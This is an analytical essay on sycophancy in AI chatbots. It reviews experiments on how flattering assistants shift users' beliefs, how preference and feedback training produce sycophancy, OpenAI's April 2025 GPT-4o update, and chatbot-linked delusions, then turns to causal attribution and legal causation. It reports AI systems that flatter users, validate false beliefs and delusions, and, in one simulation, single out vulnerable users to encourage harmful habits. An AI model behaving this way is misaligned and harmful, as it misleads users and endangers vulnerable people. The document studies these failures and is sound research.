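Most of the disagreement between the experiments disappears once their baselines are distinguished. An ordinary assistant can be better than no advice and worse than unselected evidence, because a slanted selection of arguments may still tell someone more than she knew. In the experiments on political attitudes and economic choices, a more sycophantic chatbot moved people toward their existing views relative to a less sycophantic one. Approving replies about quarrels did the same relative to disapproving ones. The experiments differ mainly in how an ordinary assistant compares with no advice,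 and only two come close to measuring that. The political experiment found no significant change in extremity, and the one with 30 decisions found convergence. Political identity may make people less willing to take in opposing considerations, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest when they warn against extending their result to political subjects.

The same comparison explains an apparent conflict about what users like. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated approving models as better and were more willing to return to them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The first experiment compared approval with criticism, while the second compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. Users may want some validation but find more of it tiresome.

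Researchers still disagree about whether users see through sycophancy. In Batista and Griffiths's model, the user is misled because she assumes that the chatbot's examples are unbiased. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, experienced users expect flattery and discount it, so only unexpected sycophancy affects them. In support, they found that the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who use AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest. But people choose how much they use AI, and frequent users may differ in other ways. Rathje and colleagues' finding that people consider sycophantic chatbots unbiased also fits poorly with this model. Even if a user discounted sycophancy perfectly and so avoided false confidence, she would learn nothing from the examples if every one merely echoed her guess.

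All four sets of experiments measured reactions within minutes. In another experiment, which lasted three weeks, sycophantic AI kept making people feel good in the moment but did not increase their intellectual humility or their sense of connection to the people in their lives. Participants also reported being less satisfied with their offline social lives. After the AI affirmed them, they expected that being understood by people close to them would take more effort, and they felt less need to discuss the problem further. A three-minute test of a decision about savings could not have detected such a change. The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann measured may be real, but over months people may also have fewer conversations with anyone who would disagree with them.

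### A holdout for a deployed assistant

To settle what a particular assistant does to its users, its developer could run a version of Twitter's holdout, with more than one comparison group. It would assign new users at random when they open an account, before the assistant has had a chance to influence them:

- **Deployed.** These users get the assistant that everyone else gets.
- **Less sycophantic.** These users get the same model, with the same knowledge and tools, but with training or instructions that reduce its tendency to favour the user's side.
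- **Delayed.** These users wait several months for access.

Comparing the deployed group with the less sycophantic group would show what the sycophancy adds, and comparing it with the delayed group would show whether people are better off with the assistant than without it. An assistant could pass one comparison and fail the other, so the company should publish both.

The less sycophantic version needs a definition that an auditor can check, and Conlon and Schwardmann's method suggests one. They sent each model two standard opening messages for each of 30 decisions, with the user leaning opposite ways in the two messages. A model that raises the same considerations in both cases is not adapting its advice to the user's leaning. All 102 other models that they tested this way raised more considerations supporting the leaning than opposing it, so a version that did this would differ from what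 people now use. A consistent model could still give everyone the same wrong answer, so the developer would also have to check that the two versions are equally accurate when the user expresses no opinion.

A holdout with only one reduced level of sycophancy may not be enough if users like some validation and the effects are uneven. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an ongoing experiment on how people respond to different levels. A holdout could include several levels, although deliberately giving people a more sycophantic assistant than the public gets would be hard to justify.

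The delayed group is the hardest to maintain, because people who can't use one assistant will open another. The comparison then measures the effect of this assistant when its rivals are available. That is useful to someone choosing between products, but not to someone asking how assistants have affected public opinion. The researchers would have to ask all participants which other assistants they use.

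Researchers should measure outcomes with surveys outside the assistant, on the same topics for all groups, chosen in advance. Studying only users who had asked about vaccines, for example, could make the groups incomparable, because the assistant may influence who asks and who keeps asking. The surveys should include questions with known answers, so that researchers can compare any rise in confidence with any rise in accuracy. A person who becomes both more confident and more accurate has not been harmed in the way that Batista and Griffiths' participants were. For quarrels, researchers could ask weeks later whether the two people had made up, instead of asking immediately whether the user intended to apologize.

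A study would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.02² ≈ 39,000 survey respondents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect as small as 0.02 standard deviations at the usual 5% level. Recruiting that many is far beyond a university laboratory but easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Even that sample would be too small to study the delusions that appear in some chat logs if they affect only a few users in a million.

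The holdout should run for at least a year, and whenever the company releases a new model, the holdout group should get a less sycophantic version of it. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effects of sycophancy with those of general improvement. Halfway through, the researchers could move a random half of the deployed group to the less sycophantic assistant. If those people's beliefs didn't change, the effect of sycophancy would have persisted after its cause was removed, as seems to have happened on X. An assistant that remembers earlier chats needs particular care, because the new version would inherit a record that the old one helped create.

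Interference would remain. Suppose the woman is in the less sycophantic group and her brother has the deployed assistant. Her assistant suggests that he may have been frightened about his rent, so she calls him. His assistant has told him that he deserves an apology, and the call goes badly. The survey records that the quarrel continued, so the less sycophantic assistant seems to have done no good, although it might have ended the quarrel if both of them had used it. Assigning whole households or towns to one version would reduce this problem but would require many more people.

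## Tracing an assistant's behaviour to its training objective

Suppose the holdout finds that the deployed assistant makes people surer of themselves than the less sycophantic one does. Critics will say this happened because the company trained its assistant to win approval. The company could reply that the assistant picked up the habit from pretraining text, or that people who write "I know I was right" are asking for support. The holdout can't settle the dispute, because it compares two finished assistants. To attribute the behaviour to the objective, someone has to change only the objective, keeping the starting model, prompts and users the same, and compare the results.

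Developers usually train an assistant in three stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then pushes the model toward answers that people prefer. Only this last stage trains the model directly for approval, so an analyst has to separate the effect of that stage from behaviour the first two had already produced.

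### How preference training can reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people favour answers that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the answer they preferred, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a model to predict people's choices from those features. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

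They also ran a test that changed only the objective. For each prompt, a version of Claude wrote 32 answers, and a reward model picked the best. They compared the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 with the same model given a request for truthful answers before the conversation it scored. The Claude 2 reward model consistently picked more sycophantic answers than the truthful version did, but on two of the three measures its picks were less sycophantic than answers taken without any selection. On those two measures, whether the Claude 2 reward increased or reduced sycophancy therefore depends on whether the baseline is a more truthful reward or no reward.

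Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, including one that selection had reduced. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages probably contributed.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimization increases sycophancy. Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and let p be the share of the model's answers that agree with it before preference training. In their idealized account, training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If m₁ is the average weight of agreeing answers and m₀ that of correcting ones, the share that agree after training is

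p′ = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Suppose 20% of answers agree before training. If agreeing answers have twice the average weight of correcting ones, agreement rises to 33%. If they have half the weight, it falls to 11%. If the model never agreed before training, it never agrees afterwards, because this kind of optimization only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give.

Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 128 answers to each of many prompts, 64 that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting answers by reward increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. A single objective can therefore make an assistant more sycophantic about some questions and less so about others, and the overall effect depends on what people ask.

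The formula also provides the definite alternative objective that the attribution needs. Subtracting a penalty λ = ln(m₁/m₀)/β from the reward of every answer that agrees with the false belief keeps agreement at its original level. In the first example, with β = 1, the penalty is about 0.69 and agreement stays at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all training outcomes that don't increase agreement, this one is closest to the outcome of the original training. They have not trained an assistant this way, and that would require software that reliably detects agreement, which people often express indirectly.

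### Before and after preference training

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved after each stage of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 checkpoints from five model families and found that two kinds of sycophancy have different origins.

When a prompt contained a wrong claim, every base model moved toward it, and moved further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. This deference comes from pretraining. When a user objected to a correct answer without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept the answer, while every later checkpoint dropped it more often than its base model did. This habit had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, so an approval objective in the later preference training can't have created it. Preference training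 reduced the habit in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in OLMo 2. Approval training could still have had an indirect influence if the answers in the fine-tuning examples came from older assistants that had been trained on approval.

Counting changed answers can also mislead. Yao and colleagues measured how far a model favoured its own answer over the one the user suggested (the lead) and how much the suggestion reduced that lead (the push). The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and the suggestion's push is 1.5, so the model switches. After further training, the lead is 5 and the push is 3, so the model keeps its answer. An auditor who counts changed answers would conclude that training had made the model less sycophantic, although the push has doubled.

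These distinctions partly explain a disagreement about where sycophancy comes from. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that base models generally give in to misleading cues much less than tuned models do, and attributes the susceptibility largely to the later stages of training. But some earlier researchers found sycophancy in base models. Yao and colleagues argue that the two sides had often measured different behaviours.

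Even when sycophancy rises during preference training, the objective may not have rewarded approval. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged OLMo 3, a small open model, on 1,000 factual questions that it had answered correctly. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

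In half of the training data, a large model had written every preferred answer and a much smaller one every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to a challenge. Training the student to favour the large model's answers over the small one's passed on this tendency, even though hardly any of the conversations contained a challenge. The preferred answers in the training data were not more agreeable than the rejected ones. About 6% of each agreed with a view expressed in the prompt, and when only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time.

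Blank and colleagues then swapped the labels on that half of the data, so that the small model's answers were always preferred. Training with the swapped labels produced a rate of 0.6%, compared with 35% with the original labels. The starting model and the prompts were the same, so the preferences caused the difference. No part of the procedure measured whether users approved, so a developer could truthfully say that it had never rewarded agreement and still have caused the sycophancy by its choice of training data.

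### Training on users' reactions

An approval objective is easier to isolate when the reward comes directly from users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of reward on small models of the time in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a safety-trained version of Llama 3 and trained it further to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by another language model. In therapy-like conversations, some of these users approved when the assistant encouraged a harmful habit, while the others preferred sound advice.

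Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as before training. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases, but in a booking task the assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began talking people out of booking instead. The simulation shows that an approval objective can have these effects, but it doesn't measure how many real users would reward harmful advice.

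Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* by changing only the mix of simulated users. They trained a Qwen model to improve the users' emotional reactions, and varied how many of the users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from none to half. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half of them written by people whom readers had judged to be at fault.

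The model told 34% of at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong before training, and 34–36% after training with no validation-seekers. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised this rate by about 3 points according to one automated judge and 4 according to another. The model still distinguished people at fault from people who weren't, but it endorsed both groups more readily. Asking for honesty hardly helped, as the rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 for those who made no request.

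When the model could see each user's goal during training, it endorsed nearly everyone who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of other at-fault posters. Williams and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their experiment. When the goals were hidden, the model couldn't tell the groups apart and became more lenient with everyone. This is a form of interference, since what some users reward during training changes what the model later tells others.

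Zhang and colleagues also kept the users but replaced the reward, using another model's rating of the whole conversation instead of the user's emotional reaction. The rater did not have access to the user's goal. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, having 50% validation-seekers instead of none still raised endorsement by 13 points, compared with 17 under the original reward. The new rating was not independent of approval, because the rater could read the user's replies. An objective can therefore reward approval without explicitly including it.

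In this experiment, the assistant's behaviour depended on both the approval objective and the validation-seeking users. The objective had almost no effect without those users, and the users could not have influenced a model that was not trained on their reactions. The evidence comes mainly from one small model with simulated users, and real users may reward different things.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

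The best-known comparison between versions of an assistant comes from OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

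This is good evidence that the update changed the assistant's behaviour, because the change appeared within days and among the same users. It is much weaker evidence about the training objective. OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In a fuller account on 2 May, it described several changes made at once, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, changes to how memory was used, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting it.

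Three changes that can each be present or absent make eight possible versions, but users saw only the one with none of the changes and the one with all three. Comparing those two can't show whether the new reward signal would have caused the problem alone, caused it only in combination with the other changes, or made no difference. Adding the signal to the old version would test whether it was sufficient, while removing it from the new version would test whether it was necessary, and the answers could differ.

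OpenAI's separate tests of each change don't fill the gap, because its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. In a pre-release trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new version, but people often like agreement, so this result didn't rule out sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

Independent evidence also gives reason to suspect the votes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of developing chatbots in production, reports that users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The developers concluded that models predicting these votes were unsuitable as a direct reward. This makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible but doesn't show how much the votes contributed to the April update.

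OpenAI came closer to isolating a cause when ChatGPT began mentioning goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that one reward signal had scored answers with creature words above otherwise similar answers without them, which is a direct comparison of what the objective rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed the signal and also filtered creature words out of the training data, so if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, either change could be the reason. Sycophancy is harder to trace because no particular word identifies it.

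### How much depends on what the user writes

The woman who quarrelled with her brother could ask, "Was I right to refuse him the money?" or write, "I'm convinced I was right to refuse him the money." In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether such differences in phrasing matter. Researchers wrote questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, turned each into statements that expressed different degrees of certainty, and gave both to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

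Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements of the same claims scored 24 percentage points higher on the researchers' scale. Sycophancy also increased with the certainty the user expressed, and was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". Because each model was the same throughout, these differences come from the wording. The prompts were artificial and each conversation had only one turn, so the gap may differ in ordinary use.

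*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) also found sycophancy in six models when the wording of a prompt took a claim for granted.

Subtracting 24 points from an assistant's sycophancy and assigning them to its users would be a mistake, because people naturally make statements when they describe their lives, and how strongly an assistant reacts to a statement depends on how its developer trained it. GPT-4o was notably more sycophantic than the other two models in the AISI study. Developers can also change the wording. When AISI had a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering, this reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. In *SWAYed by False Premises*, telling a model not to be sycophantic sometimes made sycophancy worse.

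Training and prompt wording can also reinforce each other. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that tuning models for warmth increased wrong answers more when users stated a belief than when they did not. The effect of the tuning therefore varied with the prompt.

### Dividing a joint effect

Suppose a company trains two assistants from the same model, one with a neutral objective that ignores approval and one with an approval objective. It assigns them at random to ordinary users and to users who are susceptible to flattery, and records these harms per 1,000 users:

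| | Ordinary users | Susceptible users | Effect of susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral objective | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Approval objective | 1 | 9 | +8 |
| Effect of the objective | 0 | +6 | |

The approval objective does no harm to ordinary users and causes 6 extra harms per 1,000 susceptible users. Zero harm to ordinary users is realistic only if the assistant can tell the two groups apart, as it can in the simulation by Williams and colleagues. If it can't, ordinary users may also be harmed, as Zhang and colleagues' results suggest.

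Suppose a court wants to divide the whole increase, from 1 harm to 9, between the objective and the users' susceptibility. If we change the objective first, it adds 0 harms and susceptibility then adds 8. If we change susceptibility first, it adds 2 and the objective then adds 6. We have no reason in the data to prefer either order. The results differ because 6 of the 8 extra harms occur only when both factors are present, so no experiment can determine how many of those 6 belong to each.

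The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing what a group produces together, averages the two orders. It assigns (0 + 6)/2 = 3 harms to the objective and (8 + 2)/2 = 5 to susceptibility, which splits the 6 joint harms equally. The rule is attractive because the shares always add up to the total and two factors that contribute in the same way get equal shares. But the equal split is a convention. Someone who thinks a company should answer for harms it could foresee might assign it all 6 joint harms, based on the same four measured rates.

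The shares also depend on which factors the analyst lists. Suppose the 6 joint harms occur only if the assistant also remembers earlier chats. If we add memory as a third factor, the Shapley value assigns 2 of those harms each to the objective, memory and susceptibility. Susceptibility's total is then 4, including its 2 other harms. The company chose both the objective and the memory feature, so its combined share rises from 3 to 4, although neither the assistant nor its users have changed.

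A company deciding whether to change its objective doesn't need to divide the harms between the objective and users' susceptibility. With its users as they are, replacing the approval objective would prevent 6 harms per 1,000 susceptible users. Reducing those users' risk to that of ordinary users would prevent 8. The figures add up to more than the 8 extra harms because either measure would prevent the same 6.

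The company needs to know how many of its users are susceptible. If 2% are, the approval objective raises the average from 1.04 harms per 1,000 users to 1.16. In a service with 100 million users, this small increase means 12,000 more harms, all of them to susceptible people.

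## Attribution when no experiment is possible

The 12,000 extra harms in that example are the difference between two totals, and nobody could say which users suffered them. For the rarest and most serious harms, even the totals are unknown. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. When the paper was written, the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, had documented almost 300 such cases. No researcher could ethically try to produce an episode like this, so investigators have to rely on other evidence to determine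 its cause.

### Whether the illness would have come anyway

On one account, the user and the chatbot escalate her delusion together. She mentions a delusional idea, the chatbot validates it, her conviction grows, and the next exchange goes further. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, attribute this theory to Dohnány and colleagues, who compare it to *folie à deux*, a delusion that two people share and reinforce. On the rival account, she was becoming ill anyway and her delusions incorporated the chatbot, as other people's delusions once incorporated radio and television. Mehta and colleagues cite Carlbring and Andersson's commentary, *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, on those older technologies.

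Karthik Sarma, a resident in psychiatry interviewed in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" because it leaves the cause open. One of his patients showers a lot during manic episodes, and the showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause. Heavy chatbot use may be a similar sign. He also thinks a chatbot might make an episode worse or bring it on sooner. He considers it unlikely that a chatbot would trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says nobody knows for sure. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* combines the two accounts, suggesting that vulnerable people may use chatbots more intensively and that this use then worsens their condition.

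These accounts disagree about what would have happened without the chatbot: no episode, a later or milder one, or the same one with a different theme. A separate question is what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently. Mehta and colleagues point out that a reply can encourage a delusion without doing more harm than the obvious alternative of contradicting it, because contradiction often fails.

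Medical records offer some evidence. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a study of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. They judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and was the object of the delusions in 21%. They rarely judged that it had set off new symptoms.

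This fits Sarma's second possibility best, but "worsened" is a counterfactual judgment, and the researchers made it with a rating system that nobody has clinically validated. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI with no evidence that they had used it, so AI can become the theme of a delusion without chatbot use. The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 chatbot-linked cases appeared after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model. That timing is weak evidence about the model, because chatbots were also becoming more popular and clinicians were probably learning to ask about them.

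### Four paths of influence in the chat logs

Mehta and colleagues looked for influence in chat logs donated by nineteen people, which contained 390,447 messages. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, meaning an apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. It labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing one.

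The researchers then modelled the log-odds that the next message would be delusional, which is the logarithm of the probability that it would be divided by the probability that it wouldn't. For a user's message,

log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

where α reflects how often she endorses delusions without any recent prompting, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages and z₂ that of her own. Each z rises when a delusional message appears and then decays exponentially with each turn. The β values scale these influences. A matching equation describes the chatbot's messages, which makes four paths:

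| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average push, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to herself | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message initially influences the chatbot more than four times as strongly as a delusional message from the chatbot influences the user, but the user's influence fades quickly, and after a little over two turns the chatbot's is larger. On average, the chatbot's influence on itself is by far the largest. An influence of 1.09 roughly triples the odds of another delusional message. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it.

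To test whether chatbots influence users at all, the researchers refitted the model without the chatbot-to-user path. The fit became much worse, with a chi-squared statistic of 2,988 on 3 degrees of freedom. If the path had no predictive value, a figure above 16 would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tests. The statistic measures how sure we can be that the path helps prediction, not how strong the influence is, and with 180,921 user messages even a modest influence would be unmistakable. The β values are a better guide to strength. In the model, a typical user with no recent delusional messages has about a 5% chance of endorsing a delusion, and adding 1.25 to the log-odds raises this to about 15%.

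### Prediction, hidden causes and who donated the logs

The test relies on Granger causality. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if it improves predictions of the second beyond what the second's own past allows. But one event can precede and predict another merely because they share a cause. For example, a woman's messages may become steadily stranger solely because she has not slept for three nights. If a chatbot picks up the change in her tone and endorses a delusion one message before she does, its message will help predict her next one without having influenced it.

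Errors in the labels can produce the same illusion. The labelling model missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters judged delusional. Its measured error rates imply that roughly 30 of every 1,000 user messages it labelled as not delusional were in fact delusional. Suppose the chatbot echoes the delusion after each of those 30 messages and after none of the other 970, but has no effect on users. Suppose also that users tend to stay in the same frame of mind, so 27 of the 30 missed messages (90%) are followed by another delusional one, compared with 5% of the rest. In the labelled data, a delusional reply from the chatbot then appears to raise the chance that the user's next message is delusional from 5% to 90%. The real bias must be smaller than in this extreme example, but Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as free of error. They also describe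 this kind of dependence over time as necessary but not sufficient for a causal influence.

The study's recruitment creates a different problem. Most participants belonged to the Human Line Project or came through media contacts, and they had given their logs to a study of chatbot harms. Suppose 10,000 people with odd ideas talk to a chatbot, which makes 20 of them worse and calms 40. Only the 20 have a reason to join a support group, so the chatbot would look harmful in their logs even though it helped twice as many people as it hurt. The study therefore can't show how often chatbots amplify delusions, or whether they do so on balance. Selection may also have inflated the estimate for the chatbot-to-user path, because people whom a chatbot barely influenced are less likely to blame it. But someone who blames the chatbot for an episode that would have happened anyway might also join, and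 her logs would lower the estimate.

The logs also include only people who used a chatbot. The analysis compares moments after a delusional reply with moments after other replies, so at best it estimates the effect of the chatbot's endorsements. It can't show whether these people would have become ill if they had never used the chatbot.

An experiment is possible, however, for the two of the four paths that end at the chatbot. Researchers could take a donated conversation, delete either the chatbot's or the user's earlier delusional messages, and have the same model write the next reply many times. This would test the chatbot's influence on itself, the largest of the four influences, without putting anyone at risk. Researchers would need access to the original model, which was unknown for eight of the nineteen people.

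### A simulated user who reasons perfectly

Chandra and colleagues avoid the ethical problem by simulating the user. She wants to know which of two hypotheses is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts by giving each a 50% probability. In every round she states an opinion, choosing each hypothesis with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot privately sees two facts, each with a 60% chance of favouring the true hypothesis (that vaccines are safe) and a 40% chance of favouring the false one. It reports one of these facts, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

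An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever most increases the user's belief in the opinion she has just stated, and invents a fact if necessary. The researchers varied π, the probability that a given reply was sycophantic, from 0 to 1 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value. The counterfactual baseline is π = 0, the same conversation with a chatbot that is never sycophantic. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

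In this first version, she assumes every report is impartial, so each one multiplies her odds for the side it supports by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If she starts at 50%, three reports in a row for the same side raise her confidence in it to 60%, 69% and then 77%. Her confidence passes 99% when one side is twelve reports ahead. With the impartial chatbot, the chance that the falsehood ever gets that far ahead is (0.4/0.6)¹² ≈ 0.8%. In the simulations, the rate of spirals was significantly higher than this baseline even at π = 0.1, and it reached 50% at π = 1, where the chatbot's reports don't depend on the truth at all.

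The researchers used a second baseline to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of error. They replaced the sycophantic replies with random reports, which were often false but unrelated to the user's opinion. The random reports also caused more spirals than the impartial chatbot did, but fewer than the sycophantic replies at every level. A random falsehood is as likely to contradict the user's opinion as to support it, whereas a sycophantic one always supports it.

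Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first was to stop the chatbot inventing facts, so that it could only choose between the two true ones. This reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose the fact that agreed with the user. When she voices the falsehood, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. Once she is 90% sure of the falsehood and usually voices it, about 59% of the reports from a chatbot that always cherry-picks will support it, so they lead her away from the truth even though every report is true.

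The second remedy was to warn the user. The informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic from its replies. She spiralled far less often, but still significantly more often than the baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the flattery was obvious enough for her to discount it. With both remedies together, spirals remained significantly more common than the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. For an informed user, the truthful sycophant was more dangerous than the lying one, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. There is also some evidence from real cases that warnings have limits, since Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, both continued to spiral after they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy.

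Sycophancy certainly causes spirals in the simulation, because nothing else changes between the runs. This refutes the idea that only careless or irrational people could be misled in this way, but it doesn't establish that Torres was. The simulated user learns about the world only from the chatbot, with no friends, doctors or newspapers to consult. Chandra and colleagues present her as an upper limit on how well people can resist, but a stubborn person who ignores the chatbot would be safer.

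Her initial confidence in the truth matters more. Chandra and colleagues report that greater initial confidence lowers the rate of spirals without changing the overall pattern. But few people think it as likely as not that they live in a false universe. Someone who gives the idea a 1% chance would voice it in about one message in a hundred, and the sycophantic chatbot would agree with her in the other ninety-nine that the universe is real. The model explains how a chatbot could strengthen a suspicion that a user already takes seriously, but it doesn't explain where the suspicion comes from, which is what the two sides disagree about.

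It also leaves out the path that Mehta and colleagues found to be the largest, the influence of a chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. The simulated chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion. If real chatbots repeat a delusion partly because their earlier replies expressed it, making them less sycophantic might not stop the repetition.

### The probability that exposure was necessary

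Suppose an experiment were possible after all, and it found that a system harms people on average. That still wouldn't settle whether it harmed a particular woman who used it and came to harm. For her we want the probability of necessity, the chance that she would have escaped the harm without the exposure. With Y(0) for her outcome without the exposure, where 1 means harm and 0 means none, it is

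PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | exposed and harmed)

Let p₁ be the rate of harm among exposed people and p₀ the rate among unexposed people, in an experiment that assigned exposure at random. These rates don't determine PN, but they limit it:

max{0, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, (1 − p₀)/p₁}

Say that 3 in every 1,000 exposed people come to harm and 2 in every 1,000 unexposed people. The lower limit is (3 − 2)/3, or one third, and the upper limit is 1. To see why the range is so wide, divide 1,000 people by what would happen to them in each condition. Three columns are compatible with the same two rates:

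| People per 1,000 | Exposure prevents no harm | Exposure prevents one harm | Exposure prevents two harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed either way | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmed only if exposed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Harmed only if not exposed | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability of necessity | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

In every column, 3 people come to harm if everyone is exposed and 2 if nobody is. The probability of necessity equals one third only if exposure never prevents the harm. For each person the system protects, it must injure one more to keep the number harmed under exposure at 3. If a company defends its chatbot by saying that it rescues some people in distress, that claim implies, given these rates, a higher probability that the chatbot injured the people who came to harm.

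An average can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 people have a history of mental illness, and 21 of them come to harm if exposed and 19 if not, while among the other 9,000 the numbers are 9 and 1. The overall rates are still 3 and 2 per 1,000, but the lower limit is 2/21, about 10%, for a harmed person with such a history and 8/9, about 89%, for one without. If these were the rates for chatbots and delusions, the case for blaming the chatbot would be much stronger for someone like Torres than for someone who had been ill before.

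Whether a chatbot was necessary for an outcome also depends on the period over which the outcome is defined. Suppose a woman has a psychotic episode in October because of a chatbot, and would otherwise have had it the following March. The chatbot was necessary for her to have an episode by the end of December but not for her to have one by the next summer, even though she lost five months of health because of it.

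Nobody has these rates for chatbot delusions. The Vanderbilt study doesn't compare patients who used chatbots with similar patients who didn't, and even that comparison would mislead if people use chatbots more because they are becoming ill. Without random assignment or a good substitute, the limits may be wrong.

### But-for cause, substantial factor and the case against Instagram

Courts have to decide such cases even without an experiment. Under the traditional but-for test, conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. California juries are told to look for a "substantial factor", which Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) defines as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It need not be the only cause, but it must be more than remote or trivial. This test includes the but-for test, since conduct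 that made no difference is not a substantial factor. The but-for requirement does not apply when independent causes were each sufficient to produce the harm, such as the feed and the friend's message that delivered the same video at once.

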